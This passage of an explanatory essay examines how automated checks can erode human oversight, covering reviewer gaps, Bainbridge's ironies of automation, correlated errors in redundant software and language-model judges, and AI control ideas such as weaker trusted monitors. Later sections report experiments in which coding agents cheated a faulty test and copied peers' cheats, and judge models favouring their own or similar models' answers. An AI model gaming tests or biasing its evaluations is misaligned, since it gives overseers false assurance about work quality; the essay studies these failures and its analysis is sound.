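# When automated fixes for weak human oversight erode human judgment

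## Human oversight, its gaps and the automated repairs

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person, here called a reviewer, follows the system's work, judges whether it is sound, and can stop or change it. Reviewers include pilots watching an autopilot, radiologists reading scans that software has already marked up, doctors signing an insurer's computer-generated refusals, and programmers approving an AI coding agent's commands before they run. Reviewers miss faults, sometimes most of them, and organisations often respond by adding more automation, such as a program that checks the work, an alarm, or a rule that picks out the cases a person should see. Researchers studying process plants and cockpits were already asking in the early 1980s whether this strengthens human oversight or erodes it, and regulators and AI companies now face the same question.

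### What a reviewer is there to do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. An organisation has to assign someone to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, also includes a step between monitoring and intervening, in which the reviewer evaluates the system's decisions. Much of the difficulty is in this evaluation, because a person can watch every output and have a working stop button, and still not recognise that an output is wrong.

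The job of oversight also differs between settings. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or meets a situation it can't handle, from error detection, in which a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. Pilots do both, while someone who checks benefit decisions does only error detection and doesn't have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

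*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons lawmakers keep people in oversight positions, and several have little to do with catching faults. A person may be there to take the blame, to give reasons for a decision, to protect the dignity of whoever it affects, to slow things down, or to preserve a job. A reviewer can fill some of these roles well without ever finding an error. An oversight gap, the difference between the faults a review should catch and those it does catch, matters for the corrective role, where the person is there to improve the outcome.

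Michigan's unemployment agency shows both the case for that role and its limits. The agency used a program called MIDAS to identify fraud by claimants, and for a time the program accused people and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93 per cent of those accusations to be wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 per cent were wrong, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole difference. After a class-action lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. That is a reasonable response to the 93 per cent error rate, but the 44 per cent rate suggests that many accusations could still be wrong.

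Companies rely on reviewers in the same way. IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, assuming that oncologists would catch its mistakes. According to the EDPS, many of those doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the program to challenge its recommendations confidently.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something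 similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

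None of this binds anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. The legislators said that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rest of the Act already applies in part and will apply in full in 2028.

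Article 14 sets conditions for oversight but doesn't specify a detection rate that a reviewer has to reach, and a reviewer who is aware of a bias can still be influenced by it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open problem to define when oversight is effective, or when a reviewer understands a system's limits well enough. A company could therefore meet every condition and still have a large oversight gap.

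### Five kinds of gap

Reviewers fail for different reasons, and a remedy for one reason can be useless against another.

Inattention is a familiar gap in human oversight. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip; she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. Something that kept her watching the road might have helped, since she could already see it and had the authority to brake. The NTSB faulted Uber for weak supervision of its operators and for lacking adequate means to counter their complacency.

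Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, spent so little time on each claim that being more alert would not have helped. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported from company documents that over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system that let them reject a claim without opening the patient's file. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, or roughly 100 hours in total. Members of Cigna's plans have sued. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding. If those cases did need a medical judgment, the doctors would need more time for each one, which means fewer cases per doctor or more doctors.

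The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, lacked information about MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Crootof and colleagues recount that the pilots' training materials did not describe it adequately. Boeing considered adding a warning light for when MCAS failed to activate, from which pilots would have learned that the system existed, but decided against it. The remedy for this gap is an adequate manual and a display.

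Overseers also need the skill to act on what they see, which takes training and practice. When automatic systems failed on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the pilots could not cope. The EDPS attributes this partly to their poor understanding of the automation and partly to a reliance on it that had left them ill-equipped to fly by hand.

Some reviewers see the fault and know how to correct it, but are not allowed to. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally overrule it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. These advisers needed authority in practice, and some protection when they used it. They also had heavy workloads and little training. Gaps in oversight tend to occur together, and closing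 one may only expose the next.

Article 14 and its companion cover information, skill and authority fairly directly. They cover attention mostly through the clause on awareness, and time only if "support" includes it.

### Three automated repairs

An automated repair is an automated check, monitor or threshold that an organisation adds to close an oversight gap. It is best suited to gaps caused by a lack of attention or time. For example, an alarm can prompt a driver to look back at the road, and a program that screens claims can reduce the number doctors have to read. These tools don't help when people lack authority, as when a job adviser isn't allowed to overrule the algorithm.

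In automated verification, one automated system, called a checker, reviews each piece of another system's work and passes it, blocks it or sends it back. A checker may advise a human reviewer or stand in for one, as when a second AI model decides whether a coding agent's command may run without the user's approval.

Monitoring with alerts leaves the decision to a person but changes when that person looks. A program tracks a set of measures and alerts the reviewer when one goes out of range. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, a radiologist makes the diagnosis, and separate software can flag possible misdiagnoses for a senior radiologist. The senior radiologist then looks mainly at the cases the software flags.

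A threshold is the score above which a system flags a case, blocks it or sends it to a person. Many thresholds are fixed, but a dynamic threshold moves with recent data or workload, so a transaction that would go to a reviewer on a quiet Monday may pass without review on a busy Friday. The share of cases that people sample can also vary. The EDPS recommends raising it where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

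All three repairs make two kinds of error. They miss faults, and they raise false alarms by flagging sound work. For a given checker, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose an insurer's system makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and a checker gives each a suspicion score. With a high threshold, the checker might flag 80 of the wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the sound ones. The reviewers would then have 575 files, about one in seven of them faulty. With a lower threshold, it might flag 95 of the wrong decisions but 20 per cent of the sound ones. The reviewers would then have 2,075 files, fewer than one in twenty of them faulty, and would be checking 1,500 more files to find 15 more errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The EDPS contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a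 screening programme that overlooks a breast cancer.

The arithmetic assumes that reviewers are as careful with the two-thousandth file as with the first. It also leaves out the five wrong decisions below the lower threshold, which nobody will find unless someone looks for them unprompted. Finding them takes judgment, which here means the ability to recognise a fault that no system has flagged and to act on it.

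Three terms describe how people lose judgment or stop using it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output over other evidence, including one's own observation, so a reviewer may notice a problem and still accept the output. Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has been reliable, so a reviewer may not look for the problem at all. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task.

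Gaps in human oversight, such as automation bias, are easier to define than to detect. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, according to the EDPS. That could be automation bias, but careful officers would follow the system at about the same rate if it were right 95 per cent of the time.

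### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of how automation undermines its own supervisors is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. In her account, a designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate the operator's role. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. The operator is also left with whatever tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. These leftovers are an arbitrary collection, not chosen to suit human abilities, and often little thought is given to how a person might manage them.

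The tasks left to the operator are to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, to take over or fetch someone who can. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again and find it hard to tell whether a swinging gauge means a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, and the job then demands more skill than usual.

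It also requires knowledge, which weakens without use in the same way. People readily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what follows. They forget most of what they are taught in a classroom if they don't practice it. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone who has to take over after only monitoring has very little information to act on. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Researchers have since been able to test this prediction on pilots and doctors.

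Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching for the operator, and Bainbridge asks who notices when the alarm stops working. The operator won't if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

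The last step of Bainbridge's argument is that checking the computer's decisions is "an impossible task" even for an operator who isn't bored. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check them. If the rules are fully specified, the computer applies them faster, and to more variables, than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard the operator should apply.

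She did not oppose automation or automated repairs. She thought artificial help was unavoidable where someone must notice a rare event quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse people. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault also hides the fault until it is out of control. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she thought the training should teach general strategies. She also thought it a mistake to make the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The most successful automatic systems, those that hardly ever need a person, may therefore need the most spending on training.

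The paper is mostly reasoning, supported by a modest number of studies and some plant experience. Outside the control room, its points about manual skill apply to handover but hardly at all to reviewing insurance claims, while its points about knowledge and vigilance apply to both. The "impossible task" is the most debatable step because it depends on the assumption that checking a decision is about as hard as making it. Checking is sometimes much easier, as with a completed sudoku, and a reviewer can then supervise a far more capable machine. Still, the general pattern seems to have lasted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the paper with case studies from three fields and concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Such case studies can show that a problem persists, but not how common it is.

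### The erosion argument

Bainbridge worried about what automation does to the people who supervise it. Apply the same worry to automation whose purpose is to help them supervise, and the result is an argument with four premises:

1. Human review as practised misses too much.
2. The automated repair shares information, training or definitions of error with the system it checks, so it misses some of the same faults.
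3. The repair lowers the attention, skill or standards of the people who remain.
4. These losses fall on the faults that the repair misses, or they outweigh its gains.

If all four hold, adding the repair weakens an organisation's oversight, either overall or of the faults it most needs people to catch.

The first three premises together do not show that the repair does harm. Premise 1 is common ground, since it is also why anyone wants a repair. Premise 2 concerns only machines and could be true even if no people were involved. Premise 3 could be true even if the checker shared nothing with the system it checks.

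Suppose a system produces 100 faults and a reviewer working alone catches 40. The organisation adds a checker that catches 70. If the reviewer kept catching faults at the old rate, they would find 12 of the remaining 30, for a total of 82. Instead, the reviewer relaxes and finds only 3, for a total of 73. Premise 3 is true in this example because the total is nine lower than it could have been, but the repair was still a good idea because 73 is far better than 40.

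Premise 4 can reverse the result in two ways. First, the 30 faults that the checker misses may include the most harmful ones. The reviewer now catches only 3 of those 30, down from 12, so total harm could rise even though the organisation catches more faults overall. Second, people may trust a weak checker too much. If the checker catches 20 faults and the reviewer then finds only 8 of the remaining 80, the organisation catches 28 faults instead of the 40 it caught before.

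It can be hard for an organisation to tell these cases apart, because its records contain only the faults that someone caught. A trial lasting a few weeks may also show the benefit of a checker but very little of the loss of skill, because the checker starts catching faults on the day it is switched on, while skills can take months or years to fade.

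## What makes a second check independent

Premise 2 of the erosion argument is that a checker misses some of the same faults as the system it checks. An organisation that calls its second check "independent" in effect denies this. But the word has at least four meanings, and a check can be independent in one sense but not another.

### Four kinds of independence

Two checks have independent errors if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. This is the kind of independence an organisation ultimately wants, because it determines how many faults get past both checks. It is also the hardest kind to observe. A buyer can find out whether a checker has its own data or comes from another supplier, but can only hope that its errors differ as a result.

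Independence of information means that the two checks use different inputs. Independence of premises means that they define a fault differently. Independence of organisation means that neither team answers to the other, so the people running the second check don't need the goodwill of those whose work they are checking.

Suppose an unemployment agency's program accuses claimants of fraud when their stated earnings differ from their employer's figures. The agency adds a checker that gets its own figures from the tax office. The checker will catch employers' typing errors. But if it also treats every mismatch as fraud, it will confirm the accusation against a claimant who misread the form. The checker has its own data but relies on an inherited premise. An inherited premise is an assumption, data source or definition of error that a checker or reviewer takes from the system it oversees.

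The agency could instead add a program that reads the same file and checks whether the claimant received the accusation in time to reply. This program can find unfair decisions that the fraud program cannot, even though it has no new data. It has an independent vantage, a position from which a checker or reviewer can find faults that the overseen system cannot detect in its own work.

Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a biometric match, which provides limited independence. If both look at the same blurred photograph, they are relying on the same information, so whatever misleads one may mislead the other. Giving a checker more information doesn't always help, because an explanation from the overseen system can pass on its mistake. This is one reason to withhold an AI agent's reasoning from the classifier that judges its actions.

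Organisational independence mostly affects what happens after someone finds a fault. A bank's internal team may have its own data and methods and a good record of finding errors, and still stop nothing if the head of trading can overrule it. The Polish job advisers whose managers forbade them to overrule an algorithm were in this position. Even checkers sold by rival companies can fail on the same cases because both companies trained them on the same public data.

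### How often both checks miss

A joint miss is a fault that both the checker and the reviewer let through. The joint miss rate depends on how often each of them misses and on how far their misses overlap:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ is the share of faults the reviewer misses, and m₂ is the share the checker misses. Their product, m₁m₂, is the joint miss rate when the errors are independent. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the reviewer's and checker's misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the two tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, because an outcome with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Multiplying it by ρ gives the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds or falls short of m₁m₂.

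If a reviewer misses 40 per cent of faults and a strong checker misses 10 per cent, the two together miss 0.40 × 0.10, or 4 per cent, when their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds 0.3 × √(0.24 × 0.09), or about 4.4 percentage points, which raises the joint miss rate to 8.4 per cent. A weaker checker that misses 15 per cent, but whose errors are uncorrelated with the reviewer's, gives a lower joint rate of 0.40 × 0.15, or 6 per cent.

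| Checker added to a reviewer who misses 40% | Checker's miss rate | Correlation (ρ) | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with independent errors | 10% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Strong, with correlated errors | 10% | 0.3 | 8.4% |
| Weaker, with independent errors | 15% | 0 | 6.0% |
| Much weaker, but good where the reviewer is poor | 30% | −0.3 | 5.3% |

A company that compared the checkers only on their miss rates would buy the strong one, which is the right choice only if the correlation between its errors and the reviewer's is below about 0.14. Out of 100 faults, the strong checker misses ten, and a reviewer with independent errors would catch six of them. With a correlation of 0.3, the same reviewer would catch fewer than two, because most of the ten are also hard for people. In the last row of the table, a checker that misses three faults in ten does better than either the correlated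 or the weaker alternative, because it tends to catch the faults the reviewer misses.

The formula treats all faults as equally serious and assumes that the reviewer works as carefully with the checker as without it. It also needs a value for ρ, which an organisation cannot get from its ordinary records because they don't include faults that both the reviewer and the checker missed. To estimate ρ, the organisation needs cases where the right answers are known from another source.

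### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The hope that separate work produces separate errors came to software from hardware. Two pumps usually wear out at different times, so a plant with a spare rarely loses both. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this doesn't automatically hold for software, whose failures come from design mistakes. N-version programming still relied on that hope. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions side by side, and the majority answer is used.

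In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million test cases.

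Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the errors had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and its successors.

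In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so having the same lecturers could not alone explain them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false at the limited precision the program used. More than one handled only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The programmers had not passed these mistakes on to each other, and they made them despite being about as independent as an experimenter could make them.

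Knight and Leveson offered two explanations that matter well beyond missile software. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Or compiling and testing may most easily remove mistakes peculiar to one programmer, so that the mistakes left are disproportionately shared. If the second explanation is right, then as an organisation fixes the faults its checks find, a growing proportion of the remaining faults will be ones that all its checks are bad at finding.

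The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* as a test of one hypothesis, statistical independence. They had claimed that a system built this way may be less reliable than the multiplication suggests, not that the method was useless.

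Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models, asked for programs in three languages, and got 48 versions that passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with an expected 115. Many versions made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

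Ron and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the failures of each pair of versions, which is the ρ in the joint-miss formula, taken here over all inputs. They could do this for 158 pairs of programs from different agents. In 87 of those pairs (55%) the correlation was 1, meaning that both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent (65%). Changing the agent therefore helped only a little, much less than a buyer might expect.

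Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a group of three. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very bad version accounts for more than half of all the single-version failures, and two better programs can always outvote it. The worst cases are more informative. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group of three failed on more than 419. Voting removed the failures unique to one version but left the shared ones, on which the majority could be wrong.

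### How aviation separates its checks

Measuring how often two checks fail together requires enough joint failures to count. The usual target for a fault that could destroy an airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

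Certification therefore looks at how people built and checked a system. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, defines independence as a separation of responsibilities. For the most critical software, someone other than the developer has to carry out many of the verification tasks, although a tool can sometimes do equivalent work. This is a fairly weak form of organisational independence, since the verifier may work closely with the developer in the same company. The verifier also normally checks the code against the same requirements the developer used, and can correctly confirm that the software meets those requirements even when they are wrong.

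ARP4754, the companion guidance on developing whole aircraft systems, comes closer to independence of premises. Its term "functional independence" means using different functions with different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement is less likely to defeat both. For instance, an airliner can slow down on a runway with wheel brakes or by reversing its engines' thrust. "Item development independence" means developing the hardware or software items differently, so that the same development error is less likely to appear in both.

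The Airbus A310 had a check of this sort for its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. Two programs ran on different microprocessors, and the system continuously compared their outputs. If the outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely by following backup procedures. Such a comparison reveals a fault that affects only one program, but it misses a mistake that both programs make, because their outputs still agree.

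Airborne collision avoidance separates its checks more thoroughly. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart using ground radar, flight plans and radio instructions. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry, uses none of these. It sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates their distance from the time the reply takes. It also judges danger by how soon two aircraft will be closest to each other, whereas controllers try to maintain a set distance between them. If that moment is too near, TCAS instructs the pilots to climb or descend. A controller who confuses two flights or forgets one cannot pass the error on to TCAS.

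Even so, TCAS and the controllers' screens both get an aircraft's altitude from its transponder. The two layers of protection are independent in almost every other respect, but a transponder failure can disable both. In September 2006, a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over the Amazon, killing all 154 people on the 737. The business jet's transponder had stopped transmitting, so controllers lost its reported altitude and neither aircraft's TCAS gave a warning.

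A check with its own information will sometimes contradict the system it is checking, so someone has to decide in advance which to obey. In 2002, a controller told a Russian airliner over Überlingen, Germany, to descend while the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the crew to climb. The crew followed the controller, while the pilots of a cargo aircraft on a crossing path followed their own TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, and 71 people died. The TCAS instructions would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed them. International rules now state more clearly that pilots should follow TCAS when it contradicts a controller.

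### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies now use language models to grade other models' answers, label their training data and review their actions. How independent these checks are depends on how similarly the models err. Raw agreement is a poor measure of that similarity, because accurate models often agree even when their errors are independent. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If each is right 50 per cent of the time, the figure is 50 per cent.

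Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for this. Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show, and divides by the largest excess that was possible:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

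A CAPA score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a higher score means they make more similar mistakes. Unlike an older measure, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, as well as its final choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a set of 14,042 four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed on 60 per cent of their joint errors, against 33 per cent by chance. On a leaderboard of 349 models, with mostly ten-option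 questions, pairs agreed on 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common, but accurate models shared errors even when they differed in both.

The oddest pair in Kim and colleagues' data was a model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. The two gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Someone who bought the Writer model to check the Google one would have seen it repeat the Google model's wrong answer on almost all of those questions, even though the models came from different suppliers.

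These studies probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and good models may choose the same nearly correct answer while poor ones choose various wrong answers. Where a benchmark's official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error. The studies also tested only models from 2025 or earlier, on multiple-choice questions. But the coding-agent experiment used newer models on a practical task with a carefully tested reference program, and it also found that models from different companies tended to fail together.

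If capable models are converging, the most capable checker may not add the most. Some AI control proposals, which aim to keep AI systems safe even if they are untrustworthy, use a weaker but more trusted model to check a stronger one. Goel and colleagues found some support for the general idea when they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong model tended to improve more where the two had made different mistakes, so a weaker model can have knowledge that a stronger one lacks. But this result is about training, and a weaker model may still be unable to follow the work it is checking.

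### How a judge inflates the scores of similar models

A judge model without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. In the simplest case, it marks an answer correct if it would have given the same one, so it rewards mistakes it shares with the model it is judging and penalises that model for being right where the judge is wrong. The difference between the score it gives and the true score is the share of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer, minus the share that only the judged model gets right.

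Suppose a judge marks 100 answers by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are correct. A weaker candidate gets 60 right. Both are right on 55 questions, the candidate alone is right on five, and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15, the judge awards 55 + 9 = 64 marks, four too many. A better candidate gets 90 right. Both are right on 75 questions, the candidate alone is right on 15, and both are wrong on five, with the same wrong answer on three. The judge awards 75 + 3 = 78 marks, 12 too few. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used leading models' answers as the key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, and underrated models that were more accurate.

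Such a judge is least useful on work that is better than it could produce itself, which is where an organisation would most like to have one. The machine then has the same "impossible task" that Bainbridge described for human operators.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges score the answers of 39 models. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors were more similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that could be because better models resemble good judges, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Meta model to be right 67 per cent of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Meta model scored 51 per cent. The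 study is correlational because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

Excluding a judge from marking its own answers doesn't solve this problem, because closely related models remain. But a model's preference for its own work may be a separate problem. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an early study of article summaries, tested whether models could recognize their own text and whether they scored it more highly. GPT-4 was much better at recognition than two weaker models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews the evidence and finds that the bias persists after researchers allow for quality. It also gives explanations other than self-love. A model may favor whatever is familiar, or it may consider a certain style good and so both write in it and reward it.

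To separate bias from quality, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between their own answers and equally good answers by others. They then subtracted a baseline measured in comparisons that excluded the judge's own answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more so. Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average. One weakness is that the study itself relies on model judges, because two other models, from OpenAI and Google, decided which answers were equally good. Human experts agreed with their decisions in about 80 per cent of deliberately difficult cases, which is respectable.

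Not every test finds such a bias. *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which coding agents graded code after learning who had supposedly written it. Claude rated code attributed to itself about the same as code attributed to OpenAI's Codex, and both agents gave somewhat higher marks to code they believed a person had written. This is compatible with the earlier studies if the bias depends on the content and style of the work rather than the name on it. In that case, hiding the author's name from a judge will do little to reduce it.

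### When agents see each other's work

Correlation between two models can arise while they work, as well as from their training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to see whether cheating spreads between them. The agents solved programming problems in which one automated test was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test, but an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

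Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which labelled code that passed the tests "accepted". Of those who saw an accepted cheat there, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even with no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were told in one sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with four of 68 without that sentence. Once agents learned what the faulty test rewarded, many of them adopted its definition of success and ignored their instructions.

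An accurate reviewer did not fully stop cheating from spreading between agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one there, nearly always labelled "rejected", cheated as well. In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when the honest agents stayed silent.

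Vaid planted the initial cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The agents that copied cheats were doing the work, not checking it, so the experiments don't show that a checker would pick up the habit of copying cheats. They do show that testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate how correlated their faults will be once they share a record. A company that gives its checker access to the same record should at least test whether that access changes the checker's judgments.

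### When a correlated check is good enough

A correlated checker still catches faults, often many. In the worked example, the reviewer alone misses 40 per cent of faults, and adding the strong checker reduces this to 8.4 per cent despite the correlation. Even if the reviewer also missed every fault the checker missed, the joint miss rate would be only 10 per cent. Ron and colleagues' voting programs were far from independent and still failed about a third as often as single ones. Premise 2 can therefore be true without being a reason to refuse a checker.

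A correlated check is good enough when the organisation adds it without reducing the existing review, and when the faults it shares with the reviewer are no worse than the rest. It is particularly useful where a disagreement triggers a safe response that causes little disruption. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any difference between them turned the lights red. Catching most errors is worth stopping a few trains unnecessarily.

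An organisation that assumes its checks are independent may cut back on them too far. In the example, multiplying 40 per cent by 10 per cent gives a joint miss rate of 4 per cent, less than half the true figure, and a manager who trusted that result might reasonably cut the number of reviewers. In software engineering, according to Knight and Leveson, proponents of dual programs argued that developers could run large numbers of tests without checking the outputs, so long as the two versions agreed, and that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. All of these proposals depended on the two versions not sharing faults, which nobody had tested.

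A single correlation figure can also hide a complete blind spot. Suppose the reviewer and the strong checker share a definition of error that excludes five of 100 faults, so both miss all five, while their errors on the other 95 are independent. If their overall miss rates are still 40 and 10 per cent, both will miss about seven of the same faults, and the correlation between their errors will be only about 0.2. This looks like a mild overlap that a third checker with the same definition could reduce. But that checker might catch one or both of the other two faults while still missing all five that the definition excludes.

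## Replacing human approval with an automated check

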